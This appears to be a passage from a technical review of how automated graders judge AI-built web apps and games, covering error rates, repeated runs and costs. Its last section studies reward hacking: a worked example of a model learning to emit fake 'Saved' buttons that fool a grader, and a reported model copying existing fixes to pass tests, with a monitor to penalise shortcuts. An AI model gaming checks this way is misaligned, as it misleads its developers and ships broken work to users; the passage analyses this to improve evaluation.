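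GPT-4.1 had the highest score of any model, 70.34%, but it saw both applications side by side. Grading this way is easier, and it raised the models' agreement by more than eight points on average. The agent graded one application at a time. When GPT-4.1 did the same, using the code and a first screenshot, it scored 60.86%, two pairs more than the agent.

Even this comparison may favor the agent, because the agent had the rubric and GPT-4.1 had only general rating scales. With the rubric, GPT-4.1 reached 65.0% on single applications. People who compared the pairs reached 84.56%.

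### The same accuracy with opposite errors

To see which functions a grader got wrong, Li and colleagues also wrote 502 feature tests for applications built from 105 of the requests. Each test pairs an action with its expected result, such as clicking a "Market" tab and seeing a list of cryptocurrencies. A person tried every action in the running application and recorded whether it worked.

For pass verdicts, the agent had a precision of 82.4% and a recall of 70.3%. GPT-4.1, which read the code without running it, had a precision of 72.1% and a recall of 90.0%. Each was right on 75.1% of the tests.

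These figures are enough to work out how often each grader passed a broken feature. Let w be the share of features that worked. A grader with precision P and recall R wrongly rejects w(1 − R) of all features and wrongly passes wR(1/P − 1), so

1 − accuracy = w(1 − R) + wR(1/P − 1).

Solving this for w gives about 0.56 for both graders, which matches the 279 working features that Li and colleagues report. The counts follow:

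| | Agent | GPT-4.1 reading code |
|---|---|---|
| Working features passed | 196 | 251 |
| Working features rejected | 83 (29.7%) | 28 (10.0%) |
| Broken features passed | 42 (18.8%) | 97 (43.5%) |
| Broken features rejected | 181 | 126 |
| Correct verdicts | 377 | 377 |

The code reader passed about 44% of the broken features and the agent about 19%, but the agent rejected three times as many working features as the code reader did. Someone deciding whether to release an application might well prefer the agent, because broken features that pass will reach users, but there is little reason to prefer either grader for counting how many features a builder got right.

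(A few of the "broken" features are really broken tests. By the published breakdown, about 19 of the 223 failures came from a test that was unreasonable, ambiguous or too detailed. One expected that scrolling up in a chat would log the user out.)

The two kinds of error distort a leaderboard differently. If a grader rejects a share f of working features and passes a share g of broken ones, a builder whose features work with frequency w gets the score

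w(1 − f) + (1 − w)g.

With the error rates above, four builders would score as follows:

| Features that really work | Score from the agent | Score from the code reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 44% |
| 50% | 45% | 67% |
| 80% | 60% | 81% |
| 100% | 70% | 90% |

False passes raise the lowest possible score and false fails lower the highest. Both narrow the gaps between builders' scores, so the 30 points that separate the second and third builders become about 15 under either grader. The ranking is reliable only if the grader's error rates are the same for every builder. Suppose two builders each get 80% of their features right, but one uses unusual layouts. If the grader rejects 40% of that builder's working features and 20% of the other's, and passes 20% of the broken features from both, they would score 52% and 68%.

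False fails also matter more as builders improve. If 95 of 100 features work, the agent would reject about 28 working features and 4 broken ones, so most of the faults it reported would not be real.

Li and colleagues combined the two methods. They kept the language model's verdicts on an application's purpose and visible elements, and passed a check of interactive behaviour if either grader passed it. Agreement on single applications rose from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3, a gain of about eight pairs with each model.

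The small gain is unsurprising, because a rule that accepts whatever either grader accepts also accepts both graders' false passes. If the two graders' mistakes on the 502 features were independent, this rule would be right about 74% of the time, slightly less often than either grader alone. It might be better to have a person check the features on which the graders disagree. Under the same assumption, the graders would agree on 61% of the features and be right on 91% of those. The real accuracy is probably below 91%, since some features will confuse both graders.

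### Where the errors come from

Some errors begin in the test plan. Li and colleagues' planner sometimes wrote checks too general to distinguish between two applications, or so specific that a harmless difference counted as a failure.

*WebTestBench* measures how much the plan matters. It has 100 applications built with Lovable, a commercial website generator, and 1,750 checks that people wrote and carried out, of which 448 failed. The ten models tested, all from late 2025 or early 2026, first had to write their own checks. GPT-5.1 did best, but it found only 33.3% of the defects, and only 25.8% of the defects it reported were real. Because 25.6% of the checks failed, flagging a third of the checks at random would have done about as well. The published figures are probably averages over applications, so this comparison is approximate. Some models were more cautious, such as MiMo-V2-Flash,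 which was right in 34.8% of its reports but found fewer defects.

When the models received the human checks instead of using their own, their F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) where P is precision and R is recall, rose from 26.4% to 46.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 21.9% to 49.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' own plans had covered about 80% of the checks of stated functions but only about half of those for unstated rules, such as that two people can't book the same room at the same time. F1 stayed below 50% even with the human checks, so many errors arose during the test itself.

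A later source of error is a failed action. In one *WebDevJudge* case, the agent didn't notice a "regenerate" button on the screen and reported that the function was missing. That agent also had at most 5 steps for a simple test and 15 for a complex one, so it may have rejected some working features because it ran out of steps. *WebUIProof* (2026), a benchmark of generated web interfaces, tested limits of 5, 10 and 15 steps. With more steps, its agent timed out less often and agreed with people more.

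A grader can also carry out the right action and misread the result. The agents in *WebTestBench* often mistook a slow page for a broken one. GPT-5.2 made about 62 browser calls per application, but only about two were instructions to wait. The agents also tended to pass a check when they saw no clear evidence either way, so they produced false passes as well as false failures.

Graders that rely on screenshots make similar errors when judging agents that operate software. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work across several desktop programs, describes a judge that accepted actions because they looked successful, although another window hid the real state. The judge also rejected tasks in which the agent had reached the right state and then minimised the window.

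Sometimes the agent sees the fault and explains it away. In *GUITAR-Bench*, a converter turned 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420, and the agent reported that it "works normally". When a dialog failed to close after the user created an item, another agent assumed the designer wanted people to create several in a row.

Finally, graders can read a requirement too literally. One rubric in *WebDevJudge* required a star rating for "Demonstration", and the page labeled the same rating "Presentation". A person accepted this, but a language model and the agent both rejected it, despite an instruction to accept equivalent features. Rejecting it might be reasonable if a client had asked for that exact word. Improving the grader's ability to navigate the page wouldn't remove this kind of error, because the grader has already found the right element.

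### How much have stronger agents changed this?

Later graders agree with people more often than UI-TARS-1.5 did. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on its model of the same name, grades generated websites with Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The judge reads the source code, operates the page and inspects the program's messages before deciding each check. On a sample of 130 checks, it agreed with human experts 94% of the time, and most of the disagreements were about visual quality rather than function.

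This is a large improvement on 75.1%, but a better model may not be the only reason. The GLM-5 judge could read the code as well as use the page, and the checks were different. The published figure also doesn't separate false passes from false fails or show what share of checks passed. In the main results, between 49% and 82% of checks passed, depending on the builder and the type of project, so a judge that passed everything might have agreed with the experts on well over half of the checks.

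A 6% error rate on individual checks can also distort the share of projects that pass every check, which Z.ai reports too. If a project had ten checks and the errors were independent, the judge would get all ten right only 54% of the time. GLM-5's plain HTML projects passed 76.3% of their checks, but only 38.9% of the projects passed all of them, and some of that drop could come from judge errors. The judge also ranked eight models, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.857 with the experts' ranking. With no ties, that would happen if, for example, two models two places apart swapped positions and so did two pairs of neighbours.

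Other validations give lower figures for websites. In *FronTalk* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), where builders revise a website over ten rounds of requests, a web agent agreed with people on 80.2% of pass-or-fail tests, with a kappa of 0.59. The agent had the most trouble with fine visual details. When judging which site was easier to use, it agreed with people 69.3% of the time.

*EvoWeb* (2026), which also has builders change an application repeatedly, reports 87.0% agreement between its grader and people, with a kappa of 0.69, on 100 tests of individual functions. The grader's average score was 0.770 and the human average was 0.775, so its overly high and overly low scores almost cancelled out. On 100 tests of how functions work together, the grader was too lenient on average, scoring 0.770 again while people averaged 0.720.

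The highest agreement between a judge and human annotators comes from a study of agents that operate software. *CUA-Universe* (2026) covers 16 applications, and three annotators scored a sample of runs without seeing the judge's scores. The judge had accepted 480 of these runs, and the annotators rated 475 of them fully successful and five partly successful. Overall agreement was 97.0%, with a kappa of 0.94, well above the Universal Verifier's 0.64, though on different tasks.

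### Finding faults that nobody has listed

In most of these validations, the grader knew what to check. Finding an unknown fault is harder, and the results are much worse.

In *GBQA*, Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026) had agents look for bugs in 30 generated games that contained 124 known ones. The agents sent commands directly to each game's program, so they couldn't fail by misjudging where to click. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 48.39% of the bugs (60 of 124) in 500 steps when it also had the design documents and source code. When it only played the games, it found 35.48% (44).

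Extra steps helped most with the bugs that Jiang and colleagues class as hard, which a tester can notice only by comparing moments far apart in the game. Testers had found most of the easy bugs by step 300 but were still finding more hard ones near step 500.

The 48.39% may be too generous, because the list of known bugs began with reports from an agent. A bug that agents rarely notice may not be on the list, and a model gets no credit for finding it. Three professional testers reviewed 378 of the agent's reports and confirmed 124. The other 254, about two thirds, were false alarms. Jiang and colleagues score a model only on the bugs it finds, since reviewers can filter out mistaken reports. That makes sense for a developer with a testing team, but an automatic leaderboard has no reviewer to remove the false alarms.

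*GUITAR-Bench*, from November 2026, tests newer models on deliberately inserted faults, so whether a fault exists doesn't depend on an agent noticing it. A language model inserted the faults into 20 web applications, following 26 patterns drawn from real bug fixes. The same actions were then replayed on the original and altered versions, and the benchmark kept a fault only if its symptom appeared in the altered one. After a human check, 95 faults remained. The testing agent receives the running application with no list of requirements, sees only screenshots, and can take up to 300 actions.

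Claude Opus 5.5 found 69 of the 95 when it ran in Claude Code, but only 40 in a simple harness that the authors wrote. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show where it lost the others:

| What happened to the fault | Claude Code | Simple harness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never reached the faulty element | 5 | 15 |
| It reached the element but didn't trigger the fault | 11 | 15 |
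| It triggered the fault but didn't recognise it | 10 | 25 |
| It reported the fault | 69 | 40 |

The same model missed more than twice as many faults in the simple harness, and the biggest difference was in recognising them. Validating a grader in one harness is therefore weak evidence that the same model will grade accurately in another.

Even the better combination often missed delayed failures. Claude Code found 65 of the 87 faults that were visible on the screen where the agent triggered them, but only 4 of the 8 that appeared later on another screen. Eight is too few for a reliable rate, but five of the other six agents also did worse on these faults. None of the six simple-harness models noticed that a "Create" button stops working once someone types in the search box. To find this fault, an agent has to try the button during a search, and in most runs it had no reason to.

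Using several agents would have limited benefit. The six models in the simple harness together found 53 faults, fewer than Claude Code found alone, and 18 faults were not found by any agent. *GUITAR-Bench* also gives no comparable rate of false alarms, because the applications may contain faults of their own.

### When people miss the failure too

Agreement figures, including the earlier ones for Cookie, WebCraftBench and WebGameBench, treat the human verdict as correct. But people, like agents, can miss a late failure because they stop playing before it appears, don't try the right sequence of inputs or never come back to a saved game.

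*GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) reports one of the more thorough human checks of a runtime grader. Three people with gaming experience played all 200 games in a benchmark and marked every requirement as passed or failed, without seeing the verdicts of the GPT-5.5 agent that had graded the same games. The agent agreed with the people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. But the people and the agent each had only ten minutes per game, so their agreement is not evidence about faults that appear later.

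An invented example shows how this can mislead. Of 100 games, 60 work, 20 fail within ten minutes and 20 fail later. Human testers play each game for ten minutes and catch all the early failures. One grader does the same. A second grader also catches the early failures but keeps playing and finds half of the late ones.

| | Agrees with people | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after ten minutes | 100% | 80% |
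| Keeps playing | 90% | 90% |

The better grader agrees with humans less often because the ten extra failures it finds count as false fails. Choosing between the two graders by human agreement would therefore favor the one that misses every late failure.

The evidence people receive can also limit which grader errors they catch. The annotators for *EvoWeb* judged each test from the grading agent's screenshots and recorded actions. They could notice that the agent had misread a page, but if it had never opened the right menu, they might not have known the function was there. Such a study mainly tests how well the grader interprets its evidence, and is a much weaker test of whether it collected enough.

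High agreement between people doesn't prove they are accurate either. The rubric in *WebDevJudge* made annotators more consistent, partly because it specified what to look at, so both annotators could miss a failure that the rubric omitted. People can also disagree when they know where to look. In *GUITAR-Bench*, reviewers had instructions for triggering each seeded fault, but two reviewers reached the same verdict on only 85% of the faults. A third person settled the rest, and 8 of the 103 faults failed the review.

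Seeding known faults is a better way to measure how many failures a grader misses, because the right answer doesn't depend on how long anyone plays. But the faults in *GUITAR-Bench* are small edits to applications that otherwise run normally. A generated application may lack a whole page or break in several places at once, so a grader's success rate on seeded faults may not carry over to generated applications.

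Human studies would also be more informative if graders had to supply the steps that produce each failure they report. When a grader fails an artifact that people passed, someone could follow those steps to check whether the failure is real. In the invented example, this would show that the ten apparent false fails were real failures that people missed. It would not reveal the other ten late failures, because neither the people nor the grader reported them.

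## How long and how many times should an output be run?

Passing a ten-minute test rules out failures that always appear within ten minutes under the inputs the tester tried. It is weaker evidence against failures that appear only in some runs, and no evidence against failures that take longer to appear. So it helps to decide which failures a pass should rule out before choosing how long and how many times to run the output.

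### What a series of clean runs rules out

Suppose that a fault appears in any one run with probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a fault that appears in one run out of ten (p = 0.1), this gives:

| Runs | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 29 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing the fault | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 95% | 99% |

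In the apple-catching game described earlier, the missing speed-up shows in about one round out of three, so a tester needs eight full rounds for a 96% chance of seeing it at least once.

A tester normally doesn't know p, but clean runs put an upper limit on it. The 95% limit is the value of p at which n clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After 10 clean runs, a fault could still appear in up to 30% of runs (26% by the exact formula). After 30 clean runs the limit is 10%, and after 300 it is 1%.

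*Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing* (2023) cites earlier findings that 100 reruns are usually enough to establish whether a test is flaky, meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. By the rule of three, 100 clean reruns still allow a failure rate of up to 3%. That may be acceptable for a developer's test suite, but probably not for a shop's ordering system.

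### When more runs add nothing

The formula holds only if each run has an independent chance of showing the fault. If a harness repeats the same inputs with the same random numbers, 29 runs may reveal little more than one. Data left over from one run can also affect later runs. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021), 59% of the flakiness came from the order of the tests, for example because one test left something behind that affected the next. Repeating such tests in the same order could give the same verdict every time.

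If the test's inputs can't trigger a fault, p is 0 and repeating the test won't reveal it. The apple game's clock goes wrong only after someone clicks the play-again button, so a tester could play the first round a thousand times and never see the fault. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for runs like the ones in the test.

Duration works the same way. Consider two invented faults in a game. One is an impossible level, which the game generates in one start out of ten and which a tester notices within five minutes. The other can't occur during the first ten minutes, but then has a 10% chance of crashing the game in each further minute. The table shows the chance of seeing each fault in an hour of testing:

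| How the hour is divided | Impossible level | Late crash |
|---|---|---|
| 12 runs of 5 minutes | 72% | 0% |
| 4 runs of 15 minutes | 34% | 88% |
| 2 runs of 30 minutes | 19% | 99% |
| 1 run of 60 minutes | 10% | 99% |

The late crash can't happen until ten minutes into each run, and the impossible level has another chance to appear only when a new run starts. Injecting a late state could save those ten minutes, but only if that state included whatever had been building up to the crash.

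### Short events and moving pictures

Even if the run is long enough, the grader may miss a short event that falls between frames. If a harness takes a frame every T seconds and an event lasting d seconds starts at a random moment, the chance that a frame shows it is d/T (for d less than T). At one frame a second, a 0.2-second flash appears in the frames about one time in five. At five frames a second, it would always appear.

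The reviewer that Zhou and colleagues trained on human ratings received 16 frames of each game. If those frames were spread evenly over a 73-second session, they would be 4.6 seconds apart and would catch the flash about 4% of the time. A grader with so few frames should mark a missing flash as unverified, not as broken.

Repetition helps if the flashes come at unrelated moments. A grader sampling one frame a second would have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten flashes. But if the game flashes exactly once a second, every flash falls at the same point relative to the frames, and the grader sees either all of them or none. Sampling at irregular intervals avoids this, as does choosing frames around particular events.

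*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent that checks whether artifacts meant to move by themselves actually do. The agent captures the artifact after waits of 2 seconds and 15 seconds and compares the two views. The motion counts as real if the views differ, but if they are identical, the artifact is considered frozen and fails the requirement.

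This is an easy way to catch an animation that never starts, but it doesn't show whether the movement is correct. In a driving game, the clouds may drift while the car is stuck. The apple game's second-round clock would also pass, even though it runs at twice the right speed. To catch that, the grader has to compare the amount of change with the time between the views and notice, for example, that the countdown dropped by 26 in 13 seconds.

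The rule can also fail a working animation. A pendulum that swings once a second may be in the same position in both views, so it would be sensible to add a third view at an irregular moment.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that raters preferred the revised artifacts more strongly when the reviewer had to look at them. But those reviewers also had to click and look again, so the experiment doesn't show how much the two-moment rule contributed.

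### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repetition is especially informative for agents that operate software, because the same agent may complete a task once and fail it the next time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured this with Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a user played by a language model, and a program checks the final database. In 30 of the tasks, the agent's last message also affects the grade.

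Eighteen models attempted every task 20 times. Each attempt started from restored records, because changes left by one attempt could help or spoil the next. Results for five of the models show how much an average can hide:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
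| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but Astra solved more than three times as many tasks on every attempt. Astra either always or never solved 378 of the 507 tasks, compared with only 99 for Kimi K3. One attempt is therefore a good guide to Astra's performance on most tasks, but a poor guide to Kimi K3's. Which model is better also depends on the use. Kimi K3 may suit someone who can check several attempts and keep a good one, but that option doesn't help a customer whose refund is handled only once.

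Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. There are two common ways to estimate pass^k for a task with c successes in N attempts:

C(c, k) / C(N, k) or (c/N)ᵏ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 19 successes in 20 attempts and k = 20, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.36, so scores that use different formulas aren't comparable. The last column of the table is a plain count and avoids the problem.

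Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. But some failures may not be caused by the agent, because Li, Ko and colleagues count server errors and errors in the test itself as failures. If such errors randomly affected 1% of attempts, a perfect agent would complete only 82% of tasks 20 times in a row.

The simulated user also varies, wording its replies differently each time and sometimes adding facts it was never given. An automatic audit flagged 6.3% of 19,390 replies for added facts, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. The reviewers found no added facts in the 60 unflagged replies they checked, though by the rule of three, up to 5% of unflagged replies could still contain them.

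Repeated runs sometimes add little information. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent running on Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It succeeded every time on 42 tasks, four times out of five on two, and never on six. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A tester could start with three to five runs of a sample of tasks, and add more only if many of those tasks give mixed results.

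### Why the same output gets different verdicts

Many programs use random numbers to place enemies or deal cards. A program generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, so two runs with the same seed get the same sequence. Fixing the seed makes the verdict more stable, but the tester then sees only one arrangement of enemies. It seems better to use a new seed for each run and record it so that the harness can recreate a failure.

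Network delay can change a verdict even when the program makes the same choices. A script that checks a page after two seconds will pass it if its data arrives in one second and fail it if the data takes three. Of the 358 fixes to flaky tests in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2022), 12.6% addressed network problems and another 20.7% addressed concurrency, where the result depends on the order in which the steps of simultaneous operations run.

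A busy machine has similar effects. In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) ran the tests of 52 software projects 300 times under each of 16 configurations. For 46.5% of the flaky tests, the failure rate depended on the available resources, and processor power mattered most. One test failed in 2 of 300 runs on four processor cores, but in 80 of 300 on a tenth of a core. At those rates, slowing the machine would raise the chance of seeing that failure within ten runs from 6% to 96%.

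Slowing the machine is an easy way to expose timing faults. But a failure that appears only when the output is limited to a tenth of a CPU core may never affect a real user, so the tester should check whether it can also happen at normal speed.

Time and memory limits can also determine whether an agent passes a task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing these limits raised success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours per task so that the strongest models rarely run out of time.

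Finally, the grader can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature 0 should remove this randomness, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the models companies offer online still don't always give the same answer. It attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which alter how many requests the server processes together (quoted in Willison, 2025). Judging one recording several times shows how much of the variation comes from the grader, without running the artifact again.

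When repeated runs give mixed verdicts, a majority vote is usually the wrong response. A majority vote over three runs would catch a fault that appears in one run out of ten only 2.8% of the time. Failing an artifact after any single failed run can reject working games. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of runs, a working game has a 40% chance of at least one failure in ten runs. It is better to inspect the recording of a failed run and try to reproduce the failure before deciding.

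### What the runs cost

In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) at Riot Games had agents play an unpublished 3D role-playing game with no instructions beyond "win the game". Twelve of 14 runs reached all 18 milestones, taking from 22 minutes to over two and a half hours. The median run cost $0.69 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $13.60 with GPT-6 Astra, so one Astra run cost about as much as 20 Luna runs.

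The program around the model also affects the price. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. At list prices, a run with the same model cost $0.08 through one agent and $1.86 through another, mostly because the model's host could reuse much more previously processed text with the cheaper agent.

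Maniar and Banatt reduce the cost of later tests by turning a successful session into a replay. GPT-6 Astra converts the session's record into a tree of tasks, each with a completion condition and one or more ways to meet it. During a replay, ordinary code checks the game's state and picks the next action. The first versions sometimes failed, for example because they relied on the recorded position of a character who moves, so the model revises the tree until it works. One replay then finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes without calling a model.

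Developers can run such a replay after every change to the game to check that the quest can still be completed. But it follows a known route, so repeating it on an unchanged game is unlikely to reveal anything new. It also uses commands such as walking to a named place, which bypass the mouse and keyboard. The playthroughs behind the cost figures also gave the player automatic victories in combat, so they would not have revealed an unbeatable enemy.

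Exploring an output more than once might find more bugs. In a separate test with 48 planted bugs, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 (65%), with one run per bug. If every run had the same independent chance of finding its bug, a second run would raise the expected share found to 87%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an agent that misses a bug once may miss it again for the same reason.

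All these repeats test one finished artifact. Comparing the agents that build artifacts takes more work, because each agent has to build many times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations, and a comparison based on three runs of each combination favored the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

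Large sets of tasks reduce this noise but don't remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeated a set of 500 coding tasks ten times for each of 12 configurations. The gap between a configuration's best and worst total scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

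### Dividing an hour

Suppose that an agent has built a small farming game that arranges its map at random, and that people will probably play it for 15 minutes at a time. The harness has one machine for an hour. It drives the game with an ordinary program, so no time goes on waiting for a model. One reasonable plan is:

| Part | Minutes | What a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 one-minute runs, each on a new map, trying every control | 12 | Faults that these inputs trigger on more than about 22% of maps |
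| 2 runs of 15 minutes, each with a save, a reload and a restart | 30 | Faults that always appear on this route within 15 minutes |
| Repeats | 18 | Depends on the earlier results |

If a short run fails, the harness should spend the last 18 minutes repeating it with the same map and inputs. A failure with a 10% chance of occurring in each repeat would have an 85% chance of recurring at least once. If a long run fails, there is time for only one full repeat, so the harness should load a state from shortly before the failure if it can.

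If nothing fails, the 18 minutes could be used for another long run or for 18 more short ones. A third long run would add little, because even three clean long runs would be consistent with a fault in up to 63% of such runs. Another 18 clean short runs would bring the total to 30 and lower the upper limit on the rate of early faults from 22% to about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 short runs, or five hours. Running ten copies of the game at once would cut this to half an hour, but if they overload the machine, the test itself will cause some of the failures.

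## What happens when runtime grades are used to correct or train agents?

A harness that finds a broken save button can report it to the agent that built the page, and the agent can repair it. This changes the page but not the model. A developer can also use the harness's grades as a reward in training, which makes the model more likely to produce whatever passes the harness's tests. Training affects every page the model builds afterwards, including pages that nobody will check.

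Grading errors do more damage in training than in feedback. A false pass in feedback leaves one fault unrepaired, but in training it makes that fault more common. Random errors matter less because they tend to average out over many attempts, whereas a systematic error rewards the same fault every time.

### How a small error grows

Suppose that a model asked to build save buttons writes real saving code 98% of the time, and that this code works 60% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, it writes a fake button that only displays the word "Saved". The grader accepts real saving code only when it works, but it also accepts 95% of the fake buttons. The developer has the model build many buttons, trains it on the accepted ones, and repeats the process. If the model learns to reproduce the mix it trained on, each round multiplies the odds of a fake button by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58.

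| Rounds of training | Fake buttons | Buttons the grader accepts | Buttons that save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| 5 | 17% | 66% | 50% |
| 10 | 67% | 83% | 20% |
| 15 | 95% | 93% | 3% |

Before training, the grader is right about 98% of the buttons, so a validation study would probably approve it. After 15 rounds, its scores have risen by half and almost nothing saves. The model doesn't need to understand the grader for this to happen. (Real training would also improve the honest code, which would slow the spread of fake buttons.)

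The same can happen with any judge that accepts signs of success without checking the result itself. A judge that reads code may give credit for a long, plausible function that never runs. Running the page catches some of these cases, but the model can still learn to produce pages that work only for the actions the harness tries.

### Passing the tests by a short cut

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, documents this problem in software repair. The team trained a model, Qwen-Turbo, to fix faults in real projects and rewarded it when a project's tests passed. These tests check only the final code, so they don't show whether the model worked out the fix or copied it from the internet. About 4% of attempts retrieved an existing solution. Those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so copying was rewarded more often.

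The team then added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, network access and edits, and lowered the reward for known shortcuts. During training, a reviewing agent regularly checked new attempts for shortcuts the monitor didn't yet cover. The table shows average results on three benchmarks. The first row is the sum of the other two.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
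|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed, using a known short cut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with no known short cut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

Judged by pass rate alone, the model trained without the monitor looks better. The last row may overstate the other model's performance, however, because the monitor that supplied the penalty also decided which passes were clean. If that model had learned a shortcut the monitor misses, passes that used it would be counted as clean.

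### Judges of web pages as a source of reward

For web pages, the Qwen Team built two judges. The static judge receives the source code and screenshots, and scores a checklist of about 26 items for each page. The team compared its judgments with people's on 671 tasks attempted by eight models. Its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 or 0.90, depending on which model did the judging. But on 15,698 individual comparisons, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties probably caused many of the disagreements, as they may have for Cookie.

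Agreement on individual comparisons matters more for training than leaderboard correlation does. In GRPO, a common training method, a model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The judge therefore has to tell apart several pages by one model, which is probably harder than ranking different models. The judging model with the higher leaderboard correlation had the lower agreement on individual comparisons, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation might choose the wrong one.

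In the interactive judge, a planning model reads the page's structure and writes a complete list of actions, which a browser carries out. A judging model then receives frames from the recording, the source code and the checklist. Like a fixed script, the plan can't adapt to what happens during the test, but the team chose this design because an agent that decides each step costs more to run and its errors build up.

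*The Verification Horizon* doesn't report how often the interactive judge agrees with people, but it does show that the judge is repeatable. When the team repeated parts of the process on two models' pages, each model's rating varied by at most about 30 points on a chess-style rating scale, a little less than the roughly 40-point gap between the two models. Giving the planner the checklist raised both models' ratings by about 15 points, so the score depends partly on which actions the planner includes.

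The team then trained models with each kind of judge. Under the static judges, the models wrote increasingly long styling and script code, which raised their scores. Under the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher. The team attributes this to rewarding behaviour instead of source code. That slightly overstates the difference, because the interactive judge also reads the code.

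In another experiment, a model produced four versions of each page, and the team trained it on the versions that the interactive judge preferred. Its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. But the team didn't compare it with a model trained on versions picked at random or by the static judge, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the interaction.

A better-controlled experiment in the same paper suggests that the missing comparison matters. In it, an agent that writes and runs its own tests graded whole software projects. The model scored 11.4 before training, 21.6 after training on 9,139 randomly chosen examples, and 23.5 after training on the same number of examples that the grader had approved. About 10 of the 12 points gained therefore required no grader. Training on all 19,050 examples, approved or not, raised the score to 24.8 but took more computation.

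### Two agents that build websites

*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used runtime grades both as feedback and as reward. The agent writes a website, and a vision model scores a screenshot of the first page and suggests improvements. Once the page looks good enough, a second agent tries the site's functions, which produces another score and more suggestions. This can go on for up to 20 rounds. The table shows results on WebGen-Bench with DeepSeek-V3 as the coding model. Each row adds something to the setup in the row above.

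| What the agent receives or does | Functional score | Appearance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 45.9% | 3.0 |
| Screenshot feedback | 46.6% | 3.6 |
| Feedback from using the website | 49.9% | 3.4 |
| Going back after repeated errors | 51.2% | 3.7 |
| Keeping the best version | 52.6% | 3.8 |

Using the website added 3.3 points to the functional score, the largest gain of any step. It also lowered the appearance score, probably because some functional repairs damaged the layout or caused new errors. Being able to return to an earlier version more than made up for that drop.

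Some of the 3.3 points may come from extra work, because a list of faults gives the agent a reason to continue for more rounds, and the comparison doesn't hold the number of rounds constant. The system also gets most of its lead over older tools without looking at pages. An earlier agent, Bolt.diy, scored 20.8% with the same coding model, 32 points below the full system, and the system gained 25 of those points when the agent saw only error messages.

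Lu and colleagues also trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model, using the two scores as the reward for each round. The model had already learned from another model's sessions and started at 38.9%. Training on either score alone helped only slightly, reaching 40.2% with the screenshot score and 40.4% with the interaction score, but training on their sum reached 45.4%. The method of dividing credit between rounds mattered about as much, since the same combined scores produced only 38.7% and 42.5% under two other methods.

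The trained models wrote more files and more lines of code. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign of richer websites, whereas the Qwen Team saw growing code as a sign that its models were exploiting the judge. Both could be right about their own models, but confirming either explanation requires checking whether the extra code does anything useful, not just measuring its length.

People judged about 90% of the interaction scores they reviewed to be accurate, but those scores were for websites made by models that had not trained on this reward. As the button example shows, a grader that is accurate on ordinary outputs may become less accurate once a model has learned from the grader's mistakes.

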